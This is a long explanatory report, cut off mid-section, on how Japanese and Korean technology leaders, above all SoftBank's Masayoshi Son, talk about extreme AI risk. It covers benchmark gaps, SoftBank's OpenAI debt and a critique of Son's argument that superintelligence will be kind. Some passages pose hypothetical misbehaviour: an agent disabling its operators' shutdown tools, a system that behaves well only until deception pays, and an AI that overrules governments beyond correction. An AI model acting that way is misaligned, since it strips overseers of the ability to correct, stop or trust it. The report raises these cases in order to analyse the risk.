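# What Japanese and Korean technology leaders say about extreme AI risk

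## The companies and the risks under discussion

Technology companies in Japan and South Korea make many of the chips that AI runs on, invest in the American laboratories that lead the field, and build their own AI models. Some of their leaders have spoken or signed documents about extreme risk, meaning the possibility that AI causes mass death or that people permanently lose control over it. Masayoshi Son, the founder and head of the Japanese group SoftBank, predicts machines thousands of times smarter than people. Naver and Samsung made voluntary safety pledges at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Other companies have published ethics reports and research papers, or have argued with their governments about new laws. What each company builds matters as much as what its executives say, because a promise to withhold a dangerous model means something different when the company has no such model.

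### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. Son uses the term for AI between one and ten times as capable as a human. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than any human. When Son visited South Korea's president in December 2025, he said that ASI would be 10,000 times smarter than humans, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Chief Son Meets with S. Korean Pres. Lee*. There is no scale for measuring such a multiple, so the figure shows only how large a change Son expects.

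Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. This threshold rises every few months. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, says in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different."

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers often estimate it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that are active for each fragment of text, times the number of fragments in the training data. A model with 13 billion active parameters and 20 trillion fragments of training data would need about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Lawmakers like the measure because a company can calculate it before testing the model, and Korea's AI Basic Act uses it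 to decide which models carry extra safety duties. It is only a rough guide to capability, since a better method can produce a more capable model with the same compute.

The two main forms of extreme AI risk are misuse and loss of control. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to do serious harm. For example, the system might guide someone with little training through making a dangerous virus. In loss of control, people can no longer correct or stop the system, which can happen without anyone intending harm. An AI agent running a company's computers might disable the tools its operators use to shut it down, because a shutdown would keep it from finishing its task. Restricting who may use a model helps considerably against misuse but much less against loss of control, because that risk comes from the system's own behaviour. A cyberattack can fall under either form, depending on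 whether a person ordered it.

Much corporate writing on "AI risk" concerns neither. 정 (2026), in *통제 이탈·자기개선까지…AI 위협 고도화에 빅테크도 '브레이크'* in the Korean newspaper ETNews, describes how the worry has shifted. In the early years of generative AI, it centred on false answers, bias and deepfakes. It has since widened to include AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable. The fear about self-improvement is that people would lose the ability to understand and control the resulting systems. A company can have a thorough policy on bias and false answers without having a position on this loss of control.

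### The companies

SoftBank Group is mainly an investor, with a large stake in OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. Its telecoms arm, SoftBank Corp., is helping to build a Japanese model for robots. According to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026), SoftBank Corp., Sony, NEC and Honda are the core members of Noetra, the company that began full-scale development of the model in July 2026. Noetra plans a computing centre with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which should start operating in June 2028.

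NTT, Japan's former telephone monopoly, builds a language model called tsuzumi for customers who want to keep control of their data. Telecompaper's *NTT West and Ibaraki City trial private LLM for school administration* reports that a trial of the current version, tsuzumi 2, began in October 2026 for office work in the public schools of Ibaraki, a city near Osaka. In November NTT announced an AI system that looks for security flaws in software without sending the code to an outside AI service. INTERNET Watch's *NTT、フロンティアAIに迫る脆弱性発見能力を持つソブリン型サイバーセキュリティAI技術を開発* (2026) describes the system's ability at this one task as approaching that of frontier AI.

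Sakana AI is a research company that David Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito founded in 2023. Its main product, Fugu, passes each task to a mixture of other companies' frontier models and combines their work. The company did not announce a language model series that it will train from scratch until October 2026. Sakana AI (2026) expects to release the first, small version in spring 2027 if all goes well.

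In June 2025 the Korean government launched a competition to produce a national AI model, with public money and computing power for the teams that advance through each round. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are still competing.

Naver, Korea's largest internet company, runs the country's main search engine and builds the HyperCLOVA X models. It left the contest in January 2026. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) explains that the government disqualified Naver for processing images and sound with components from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family. Kakao, which runs the messaging app KakaoTalk, also develops language models. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) lists it among the prominent developers eliminated from the contest.

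Samsung mainly makes hardware such as memory chips, phones and household electronics. It supplies AI companies more than it competes with them, although Kan and colleagues report a plan for a computing centre with more than 50,000 Nvidia chips.

LG AI Research, the LG group's AI laboratory, builds the EXAONE models for expert work in industry. Upstage is a start-up whose Solar models do office tasks such as drafting reports and filling in spreadsheets. 안 (2026) reports in *업스테이지, 독파모 2차 '솔라 오픈2' 공개…"GPU 2장으로 실무형 AI 구현"* that Upstage's July 2026 model, Solar Open2, has 250 billion parameters yet runs on two high-end chips. Both companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download. This matters for misuse because a developer cannot take back a model once others have copies.

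### How far behind the leaders they are

The most convenient measure for comparing Korean and American models is the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis, the company that publishes it, runs every model through the same tests and combines the results into one score. Money Today (2026) gives the Korean models' scores for late August 2026. *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"* (장, 2026) gives the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day before Artificial Analysis changed its tests.

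| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI (US) | 61 |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies (Korea) | 47 |
| Solar Pro 4 | Upstage (Korea) | 42 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom (Korea) | 35 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research (Korea) | 31 |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored higher than Astra that day. LG's model had about half the score of the American leaders, and Upstage's had about two thirds. The Korean contest aimed for 95 percent of the leaders' performance, or a score of about 58. In the experience of Kan and colleagues, a gap of ten points or more on this index has almost always meant a step change in what a model can do, and LG's model was about 30 points behind.

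Motif, a start-up with fewer than 30 people, had the best model from any country other than the United States and China, and Upstage had the next best, so no Japanese model on the index scored above 42. However, Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports that its Fugu system beats Fable 5, a leading model from the American company Anthropic, on complex coding and reasoning tasks. Fugu does this by directing other companies' frontier models, so it would become less capable if those companies cut off access.

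The gap with Chinese models is smaller, at least on some tasks. In November 2026 LG presented K-EXAONE 2.5, an improved version of the model in the table. 황 (2026), in *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상*, reports that in LG's own measurements it scored 74.6 on a test of office automation, compared with 74.9 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 71.6 for GLM 5.3, also Chinese. On a test of software engineering it scored 59.2, slightly ahead of DeepSeek's 58.4.

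No figure exists for Naver, Samsung or Kakao that would fit in the table. Naver's HyperCLOVA X SEED Think scored 44 in December 2025, when the leaders scored 73, according to AJP's *Naver's new AI model ranks second among Korean models in global benchmark*. But that was on an older, easier version of the index, and scores from different versions are not comparable. LG's EXAONE 4.0 scored 43 on the old version, while its successor, the first K-EXAONE, gets an estimated 14 on a later one, according to Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE*.

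The index's second weakness here is that none of the nine tests behind its August scores measures whether a model could help someone build a weapon or would resist its operators. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두* (서, 2026) lists the tests, which include coding, banking tasks, physics problems and reading long documents. A low score makes serious danger less likely but does not rule it out, since a model of middling general ability can still be very good at one harmful task.

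The companies also intend to build more capable models. Im Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, argues that small models alone will not close the gap with the big American companies and that a large increase in size is necessary, according to 안 and 서 (2026) in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*. He hopes to have a frontier-level model by January 2027. Money is the obvious obstacle. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States, $12.4 billion in China and about $1 billion in Korea, according to Stanford University figures in 吳 (2026), *美中稱霸全球AI市場 韓國K-AI四大企業競逐核心模型*.

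### Sovereign AI

Sovereign AI is the policy of building and running capable AI models within one's own country. The main reason for it is to reduce dependence on others. Kan and colleagues point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and the United States government decide who may use the best models, and that the government temporarily banned Fable 5 in 2026. In a post that Nam quotes, Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without it "could become far wider than it is today". He gave parliament the more practical reasons of wider AI use in industry and government and defence against cyberattacks. In Japan the arguments focus more on robots and secrecy. Noetra, in which a national research institute takes part, wants Japan to lead in AI for machines that move and work in the physical world, and NTT promises customers that their code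 will stay in Japan. Sakana's Ha adds that models need to fit Japanese values. A danger such as cyberattack can thus become an argument for building more powerful AI, and executives who hope for state support have an incentive to make that argument.

### What each kind of statement can show

If someone repeats a forecast for years and stakes large sums on it, as Son has, the forecast is fair evidence of what that person believes about the technology's power. It is poor evidence of how the person's company will behave, because someone can expect superintelligence and still do nothing about its dangers. Investors also gain when other people share their expectations. Some forecasts can be tested. Anyone will be able to see in early 2027 whether LG has its frontier-level model, but "10,000 times smarter" may never be measurable.

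Managers at Naver and Samsung publicly accepted the wording of the Seoul commitments, so outsiders can later compare what the companies pledged with what they delivered. The pledges are voluntary, though, and a promise to hold back a dangerous model is easy to make while a company has no model close to that dangerous.

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for assessing dangerous capabilities and deciding when not to develop or release a model. Readers can learn far more from it than from a pledge, including which dangers the company considered, what test result would stop a release, and who makes the decision. But the framework doesn't establish whether the company would follow its rules when doing so cost it money, and a developer well behind the frontier may not have faced that choice yet. The company can also rewrite the rules, so readers can sometimes learn more by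 comparing successive versions than by reading either one alone.

Ethics reports cover about a year of committees, reviews, training and tests. They provide some evidence of a company's conduct, but the company chooses what to include. Customers and officials also read them. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that when the Korean ministry kept LG in the national contest in August 2026, it said LG's model had rated highly for reliability and risk management. The surviving teams got more computing power, so a reputation for care can benefit a company, and reports that build one are partly advertising.

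Research papers show what a company's scientists worked on and what their systems did, often in enough detail for others to check. Sakana's Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, implements an old idea for a program that improves itself, so it is relevant to recursive self-improvement whatever Sakana's managers say about the risk. Warnings in a paper express its authors' views and do not bind the people who decide on products.

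A company's position on the AI Basic Act or on calls to slow AI development shows which burdens it wants to avoid. A company that asks for a rule restricting its own business gives stronger evidence of concern than one that asks for rules on its rivals. Opposition is harder to interpret because an executive may take a danger seriously and still think a particular law is badly drafted, or fear that it would hand the home market to foreign firms. Silence is even harder to interpret. Managers may say nothing about loss of control because they doubt it could happen, because they see it as a problem for the American laboratories, or because nobody has asked them.

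## Masayoshi Son's forecasts and his case for a kind superintelligence

Masayoshi Son says superintelligence will arrive soon and will treat people well. Since 2017, he has predicted when it will arrive and how many times smarter than humans it will be, mostly in speeches to customers and shareholders. He has said it will treat people well when answering questions from worried people, in his annual letters and in a meeting with South Korea's president. This second claim matters more for extreme risk, because if Son is wrong about it, an early arrival would be bad for people.

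### The forecasts

The table lists Son's main forecasts up to June 2026. Each year in parentheses is the date of the forecast plus the time span he gave.

| Occasion | What would happen | By when | Son's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017, Barcelona | Computers exceed human intelligence | Within 30 years (2047) | An IQ 1,000 times the average person's |
| October 2023, SoftBank World | AGI | Within 10 years (2033) | 10 times all humanity combined |
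| October 2023, SoftBank World | ASI | About 10 years after AGI (about 2043) | 10,000 times all humanity combined |
| June 2024, shareholder meeting | AGI | In 3 to 5 years (2027–2029) | 1 to 10 times a person |
| June 2024, shareholder meeting | ASI | In about 10 years (about 2034) | 10,000 times any genius |
| October 2024, SoftBank World | ASI | Within 10 years (2034) | 10,000 times human intellect |
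| June 2025, annual letter | A few companies lead in ASI | In 10 years (2035) | Value of at least 5% of world GDP |
| June 2026, shareholder meeting | Son brings about ASI | In his 70s (2027–2037) | 10,000 times a person |

The Barcelona forecast was the most cautious. Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, reports that Son made it at the telecoms industry's yearly conference and joked that people would be "less than our shoes", since even sneakers would contain more computing power than a person. When someone asked whether this could be dangerous, Son answered that AI would be a partner if people used it right and a risk if they misused it, but he did not mention loss of control.

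At SoftBank World, the group's yearly conference for business customers, Son said in October 2023 that AGI would come within ten years and be ten times more intelligent than all people put together, according to a Reuters report carried by CNN (2023). Kita City's *アントレプレナーの生き方（5）*, a Tokyo district's handout on entrepreneurs, summarises the speech in more detail and adds the forecast for ASI. Taylor (2023), in *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish*, gives 2030 as Son's date for AI ten times as intelligent as humanity. That date is compatible with "within ten years", but 2033 is the safer reading of his forecast.

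In that speech, Son predicted that in twenty years AI would be as far ahead of people as people are of goldfish. He also asked the audience, "Do you want to be a goldfish?", meaning someone who refuses to use AI and falls behind. The two comparisons don't fit together well, because an AI that far ahead of everybody would be that far ahead of early adopters too.

Eight months later, at SoftBank's shareholder meeting on 21 June 2024, Son gave much closer dates, putting AGI three to five years away and ASI about ten (full transcript in SoftBank Group, *第44回定時株主総会*, 2024). He told shareholders that his usual public figure for AGI, within ten years, had been deliberately modest. His English letter of the same date, *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity* (Son, 2024), gives the ten-year figure. *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade*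 (Robson, 2024) also reports three to five years for AGI. AI News (2024) gives 2030 for AGI and 2035 for ASI, slightly later than the transcript implies.

Son repeated the ASI forecast at SoftBank World that October, according to the start-up site StartupTalky. Junichi Miyakawa, head of the telecoms arm SoftBank Corp., was more tentative at the same event. SoftBank (2024) quotes him as expecting that AGI "may" come within a few years and ASI within ten. Miyakawa also thought AI might already have passed the "Singularity", which he defined as the point where it surpasses human intelligence. That is hard to reconcile with AGI still being a few years off, unless the two terms measure different things.

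In SoftBank Group's *It all began with a photo*, his letter of 27 June 2025, Son predicted that within ten years a small number of ASI companies would generate value equal to at least 5 percent of world GDP, possibly with profit margins near 50 percent. He wants SoftBank to be one of them. In July 2026 he told executives in Tokyo that AI-related industries would make up about 20 percent of world GDP in 2040, Ono (2026) reports in *Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward*. Economists could check both figures if they first agreed on which businesses to count.

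At SoftBank's shareholder meeting on 24 June 2026, Son complained about people who think investors have overpaid for AI companies. AsiaOne's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son* (2026) puts his complaint in its headline, while Constellation Research's *The world according to Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son*, which draws on an English transcript, has the milder "insult". On timing, Son said only that he would stay for another 10 to 15 years and devote his 70s to ASI. Jiji Press' *Masayoshi Son Vows to Lead SoftBank Group for Another Decade* (2026) reports that he had previously meant to hand over before turning 70. His new plan is consistent with ASI arriving in 2034 or several years later.

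Between 2017 and 2024, Son brought forward his predicted date for machines smarter than people by almost two decades. He brought forward his date for ASI by about nine years in eight months, and it has stayed near the mid-2030s since. None of his predicted dates has passed yet. The earliest is for AGI, which he predicted would arrive between June 2027 and June 2029.

Some of this movement comes from a change of definition. Son compared AI with all of humanity combined in 2023, but with one genius in 2024. If the intelligence of the world's eight billion or so people can be added up, as the 2023 definition assumes, and a genius equals ten ordinary people, as Son said in 2024, then the standard for ASI fell by a factor of about 800 million. The speeches sound more alike than they are because the number in the forecast stayed at 10,000.

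### Where the figure of 10,000 comes from

Son based the figure on a comparison of neuron counts. According to Kita City's handout, he told the 2023 conference that a goldfish has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person. He then applied the same ratio to people and future AI. The neuron ratio is roughly right for a small fish, since a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a ten-thousandth of that is 8.6 million.

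Son told shareholders in June 2024 that he had chosen the ratio of 10,000 himself and that, as far as he knew, nobody else had put a number on ASI. Nothing about computers makes 10,000 a natural stopping point, and he said a multiple of 100 would also do because people would be no match for the machine in either case.

Counting neurons is a poor way to measure intelligence, since African elephants have about three times as many as people do. The closest equivalent in an AI model is its parameters, which resemble the connections between neurons more than the neurons themselves. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections. Ten thousand times as many would be 10¹⁸ parameters, or four million times the number in Upstage's Solar Open2. But Son pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI's models could already pass exams at PhD level. If a model can do that with far fewer connections than a brain, the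 number of connections does not decide how capable it is.

IQ and speed also have problems as measures. An IQ score ranks someone against other people, with the average set at 100, so "1,000 times the average" has no meaning on that scale. Speed is easy to measure, but computers passed the mark long ago. A shareholder raised this point in a written question for the 2024 meeting, agreeing with Son's direction but asking for the logic behind the 10,000. The question appears in SoftBank Group's *第44回定時株主総会*, a list of questions from shareholders. Son did not answer it at the meeting.

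It might be possible to measure ASI by its results. In his 2024 letter, Son suggests that ASI could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, so a matching fall in deaths would leave about 120. That would be a clear test of road safety but not a general measure, because some tasks have a ceiling and no single multiple can hold for all of them. At noughts and crosses, for instance, no machine can be 10,000 times better than a careful ten-year-old, because perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw.

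Nobody will ever be able to show whether ASI, as Son defines it, has arrived. This matters less than it seems for the question of danger, because people could lose control of a system far less capable than anything Son would call ASI.

### How ASI would arise, and what Son wants it for

In Son's brief account of how AGI leads to ASI, many AGI systems connect to one another, like neurons in a brain, and each spurs the others to improve. He told shareholders in 2024 that human geniuses had driven progress for 200,000 years by stimulating other geniuses. He expects AGI systems to take over that role and, because they are smarter than people, to keep progress accelerating without end. Son is describing recursive self-improvement, although he doesn't use the term, and he treats the handover from humans to AGI as the goal.

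Son thinks AGI alone would change too little. He argues that a machine as clever as a person can replace a person, but people would go on living as they do now. His father died of cancer in 2023 and his mother had a stroke, and he believes ASI could prevent both diseases. He also mentions pandemics, earthquakes, an approaching asteroid and the next ice age. Daniel (2024), in *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*, quotes him telling shareholders, "I think I was born to realize ASI." He described his earlier investments, including Uber and Alibaba, as only a warm-up.

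When a 22-year-old shareholder asked how to prepare for ASI, Son answered that nobody could avoid it, so it was better to start using AI now and to think about what makes a good life. He advised the young man to ignore half-expert critics who say that AI has limits. In these speeches Son scorns people who doubt that AI will be powerful or profitable, but he has usually reassured those who fear it.

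### The meeting with President Lee

Son offered some of that reassurance to Lee Jae-myung, South Korea's president, in a 70-minute meeting at the presidential office in Seoul on 5 December 2025. The ministers for science and industry also attended. According to Financial News' *Masayoshi Son* (2025), Lee thanked Son for advice during Korea's trade negotiations with the United States, asked him to act as a bridge to Japan on AI, and said he wanted everyone to be able to use AI as easily as running water. Korea hopes to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and Lee asked for suggestions. He added that his government recognised AI's benefits and risks and aimed to minimise the risks, according to iTiger's *South Korean President Meets SoftBank CEO to Discuss AI Collaboration*.

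Son's suggestion was "ASI, ASI, ASI", according to the headline of Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Meets with Chairman Masayoshi Son on December 5*. He then used the goldfish comparison to explain what he meant. The most complete English account is the Agence France-Presse report in SpaceDaily's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025). Son told Lee that a human brain is 10,000 times greater than a goldfish's and that AI would surpass people by the same margin: "we will become fish". In 2023 he had suggested that people could avoid being goldfish by adopting AI, but this time he offered no escape. Financial News quotes him as saying that the gap was a matter of hardware and that training or experience would not close it.

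Son moved from goldfish to pets in general. He said people try to make their pets happy and live in peace with them, and ASI would do the same with people. He also said that people have no need to eat their pets, and ASI would have no need to eat people, because "ASI does not eat protein." He finished with "don't worry". Lee laughed and said he was "a bit concerned now".

The president's more serious worry was about literature. He accepted that ASI would probably win Nobel prizes in the sciences, but asked whether it could also win the literature prize, which the Korean novelist Han Kang received in 2024. He said he did not think this would be desirable. "I think it will," Son replied, according to SpaceDaily. According to Financial News, Son said only that it was possible.

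iTiger reports that Son also urged people to move beyond trying to control, educate or regulate AI. This is his most direct statement about control, and it goes further than his talk of pets. An editorial in the same Korean newspaper, Financial News' *Advice from Masayoshi Son, Who Identified 'Energy' as Korea's Weakness* (2025), puts his message more gently: countries should find ways to use ASI for human happiness instead of fearing it. The editorial spends most of its length on his other piece of advice, which was that Korea needs much more electricity.

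Neither man discussed in any detail what would happen if ASI turned out to be unfriendly. Lee had reason to keep the conversation pleasant, since his office announced a plan the same day to train 1,400 chip specialists with Arm, the British chip designer that SoftBank controls. He pressed Son on whether people would still matter in a field they care about. That is a reasonable question for a president, but it is a different problem from mass death or loss of control.

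### The argument for kindness

Son has not set out his reasons in one place, so the argument below combines his answers to shareholders in June 2024, his June 2025 letter and his remarks to Lee.

1. Emotion is part of intelligence, so an AI with many more neurons than a person will have emotions.
2. As emotions develop, they grow into compassion.
3. People made AI and raised it, so its compassion will extend to them.
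4. ASI will need nothing that it would have to take from people.
5. Some people with nuclear weapons are more dangerous than ASI, and ASI would protect everyone else from them.
6. ASI will therefore treat people as people treat their pets, and that will be a good life.

Son supports the first premise by pointing to dogs and cats. He told shareholders that these animals have emotions, which arise as brain cells connect and disconnect, so it would be strange if a machine with far more neurons had none. He thought something like feeling had begun to appear in GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, and said its head, Sam Altman, had a similar impression. However, the number of neurons doesn't explain why animals have the feelings they have. Fear kept their ancestors away from predators, and attachment kept their young alive. AI systems have no such history. They learn from human writing, which is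 full of affection, so they can produce affectionate sentences whether or not they feel anything.

Son could answer that feelings don't matter much, because people are safe with a machine that always acts as a kind person would, even if it feels nothing. This is a better position than the one he took, but it abandons the first premise. He would then need another reason to expect kind behaviour, one that holds even when nobody could stop the machine from behaving badly.

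The second premise is weak because emotions include rage and jealousy. Son's fifth premise also counts against it, because the people he fears with nuclear bombs have as many neurons as anyone else. Intelligence is largely skill at reaching goals, and greater skill helps with bad goals as much as with good ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

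Son replies to this in his 2025 letter. He concedes that an AI more capable than people but without empathy "could pose significant risks", but then writes that he does not believe AI is "that foolish". He seems to regard cruelty as a kind of stupidity, which a sufficiently intelligent being would outgrow. Some philosophers hold a more careful version of this view, that moral truths exist and reason can discover them, so a better reasoner would discover more. They may be right, but a being can know what is good without caring about it, just as a skilled swindler often understands a victim's feelings very well without caring about them.

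The letter's only support for the third premise is that humanity "created and nurtured" AI. Son appears to have in mind something like a child who grows up to love its parents. But children are born ready to form attachments, and their upbringing builds on that. AI developers start with a network of random numbers. They first train it to predict text, both kind and cruel, and then adjust it so that its answers get high scores from human or automatic graders. The graders can observe how the system behaves but have no reliable way to determine why. A system that cares about people would behave just like one that has only learned which answers score well, until the second could gain by behaving differently.

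Son has not explained how training would produce a caring superintelligence. SoftBank Group's *Message from Chairman & CEO*, his current statement of strategy, says ASI must "operate in harmony with human reason and morality" but gives no method for this. Others would do much of that work anyway, because SoftBank relies on OpenAI for its most advanced models.

Son can point to present-day AI as a fairly good reply. Developers write down principles for their models and train the models to follow them, and the resulting assistants are mostly considerate and refuse many harmful requests. So human writing and deliberate training can apparently produce something that works like kindness. But nobody knows whether it would last. Premise three is about a system that its developers couldn't retrain or switch off, and all the evidence comes from systems where they still can.

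Son's remark about protein addresses a fear that few people have. People who worry about ASI mostly worry that it would take things people need, without malice or appetite, much as a town that drains a marsh to build houses harms the frogs without hating them. AI runs on electricity, chips, land and cooling water, as Son knows well. In his 2024 letter he wrote that power shortages could become the biggest bottleneck, and in July 2026 he estimated that AI would need almost $5 trillion of investment a year. The 260,000 Nvidia processors promised to Korea would need one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, according to the Financial News editorial. A system with an ambitious goal would have a use for far more than that, and people already use much of the available land and power.

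When a shareholder asked about electricity in 2024, Son pointed to fusion, renewable energy and Arm's efficient chips. His answer could be extended into a reply to the resource objection. If ASI finds ways to produce enormous amounts of energy, there will be less to compete for, and people will need only a tiny share. A superintelligence would then give up very little by leaving them alone, but one that was indifferent to people would have no reason to give up even that. Premise four therefore helps only if the machine already cares about people, as it would under premises two and three.

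Premise five was Son's answer to a shareholder who asked whether ASI could end war. He thought it could. He said he expected ASI to use its intelligence to protect people from harm, whereas many people fear that AI will wipe out humanity. One difficulty is that the people he fears might also get control of an advanced AI system and misuse it. Another is that, to stop a government from using its nuclear weapons, ASI would need the power to overrule governments, and then nobody could correct it if it made a mistake.

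The argument is more persuasive as a comparison of risks. Humanity already faces some chance of nuclear war or a terrible pandemic, and ASI might remove more danger than it adds. Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe this century is 10 percent without ASI, and ASI would cut it to 1 percent while adding a 5 percent risk of its own. The total would fall from 10 percent to about 6. If the risk from ASI were 20 percent, the total would roughly double. These figures are illustrative, but the argument depends entirely on the real ones, and Son has not offered any.

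Son's comparison with pets covers only the few species that people keep as companions. People also kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, and they poison rats and clear forests without wanting to eat what lives there. Most of these examples would be alarming if ASI treated people the way people treat animals in general. Son can fairly say that ASI has no use for meat, but that answers only the example of farming, not those of the rats and forests. He could also say that people have become kinder to animals as they have grown richer and learned more, and that ASI would be very rich and know a great deal. People in many countries do treat animals better than they used to, but people also farm more animals than ever.

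The owner of even a well-kept pet decides what it eats, where it goes, whether it breeds and when the vet should end its life. A goldfish cannot correct its owner's mistakes. If everything Son told Lee came true, people would be comfortable but would have permanently lost control over AI, which is an extreme risk even if nobody dies of it. Some people might accept that in exchange for an end to cancer and war, but it is a lot to accept, and Son presented this future to Lee as a reason not to worry.

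Son now describes ASI as "a tool, a colleague, and a partner" and says humanity will be happier if it uses ASI "in the right way". This conflicts with his goldfish comparison. If people are to ASI as goldfish are to their owners, they will not be able to decide how to use it, and advice about proper use will not help them. The two descriptions can be reconciled if ASI is far more capable than people but still does what they ask, much as a surgeon knows more than the patient but does not operate without consent. Many safety researchers hope to build something like this, but they would have to train it to accept correction from people much less intelligent than itself, and they do not yet know how to do that reliably.

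## SoftBank's stake in OpenAI and Son's warning of October 2026

SoftBank has borrowed heavily to invest about $64.6 billion in OpenAI, for a stake of roughly 13 percent. Son therefore has a large financial interest in how fast AI develops and in what people believe about its dangers. In September 2026 SoftBank's shares fell sharply after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. Three weeks later, in Kyoto, Son said that superintelligence could become "super dangerous" in the wrong hands, although ten months earlier he had told South Korea's president not to worry.

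### The stake and the debt behind it

SoftBank began investing in OpenAI in 2024. It paid $7.5 billion in April 2025 and $22.5 billion that December, which brought its share to about 11 percent, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). In February 2026 the group agreed to invest another $30 billion. It paid this in three equal parts on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), which cites SoftBank's November results.

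The table shows SoftBank's main borrowing in 2026. The figures come from Stanciuc's *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (2026) and a Reuters report in Gulf Times, *SoftBank raises $11.1bn in world's biggest high-yield corporate bond sale* (2026).

| When | Type of borrowing | Amount | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Bridge loan | $40 billion available, $30 billion drawn | Since repaid |
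| Summer | Margin loan | $10 billion | OpenAI shares as security |
| September | Bank loan | $11.87 billion | Two years, about 20 banks |
| September | Bonds for Japanese savers | $6.3 billion | Sold in yen |
| September | High-yield bonds | $11.1 billion | Interest of 7.125 to 9.75 percent |

A bridge loan covers a borrower until it finds longer-term money. SoftBank took this one out mainly to pay OpenAI, and SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) confirms that the July payment came from the bridge loan. The October payment came from the high-yield bonds. The last four items in the table add up to about $39 billion, but not all of it went to OpenAI, because SoftBank is also buying a robotics business and a data-centre investor. The bank loan is the least certain item because Bloomberg learned of it from people familiar with the deal and SoftBank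 declined to comment.

High-yield bonds, or junk bonds, come from borrowers with weak credit ratings, who must pay more interest. SoftBank's sale was the largest of its kind on record. SoftBank owes about $1 billion a year in interest on these bonds alone, whether or not OpenAI prospers. On a similar sale in 2021, it paid interest of between 2.125 and 5.25 percent. Insuring $10 million of SoftBank's debt against default cost more than $400,000 a year in late September, up from about $280,000 in June.

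Mark Chapman of the research firm CreditSights calculates that Arm and OpenAI make up three quarters of SoftBank's asset value. If both lost a fifth of their value, SoftBank's assets would shrink by 15 percent while its debts stayed the same. A slowdown in AI development could cause such a loss, because investors value both companies on the expectation of rapid growth. A slowdown could also make it harder for SoftBank to raise cash by selling OpenAI shares on a stock exchange, and OpenAI had already postponed its listing. Makiko Yoshimura of the rating agency S&P was less worried about the postponement, because Arm's share price had risen strongly.

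### The market fall of 14 September

Monday 14 September was investors' first chance to trade on the weekend's calls for slower development. At the day's low, SoftBank's shares were down 13 percent in Tokyo, their steepest drop since 17 July, Stanciuc reports. AsiaAI.FYI's *SoftBank and Kioxia Drop on US AI Warnings* (2026), which draws on the Japanese site ITmedia, gives 13.2 percent without saying whether this was the low or the close. The figures are close enough that both may refer to the low, in which case SoftBank closed down less than 13.2 percent.

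AsiaAI.FYI also reports that shares in the Japanese memory maker Kioxia fell 9.8 percent, those in its Korean rival SK hynix 5.3 percent and those in Samsung 3.7 percent, again without specifying whether the figures refer to the day's low or the close. The chipmakers sell to the companies that might slow down, so investors had reason to expect fewer orders.

Euronews' *SoftBank shares plunge as calls grow to slow AI development* (2026) attributes the fall to these calls. They are the most likely cause, since so many AI companies' shares fell together. But SoftBank's fall was about three and a half times Samsung's, and some of the difference probably reflects worry about SoftBank's debt. News of the $11.87 billion loan came out the same day, and the group was about to meet investors in New York to sell the high-yield bonds. Investors were pricing future profits rather than the chance of a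 catastrophe. Still, after that day Son could hardly doubt that public worry about AI safety could cost SoftBank money.

### The speech in Kyoto

Son spoke on Sunday 4 October at a side event of the Science and Technology in Society forum, a yearly meeting of scientists, officials and executives. He appeared beside Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office and had come to launch the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, a declaration endorsed by 17 countries. According to *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous"* (Constantin, 2026), the declaration describes a future in which robotic laboratories run hundreds of experiments at once, and it never uses the words "artificial intelligence". Representatives of Japan, South Korea, Britain, Germany and other countries also took the stage.

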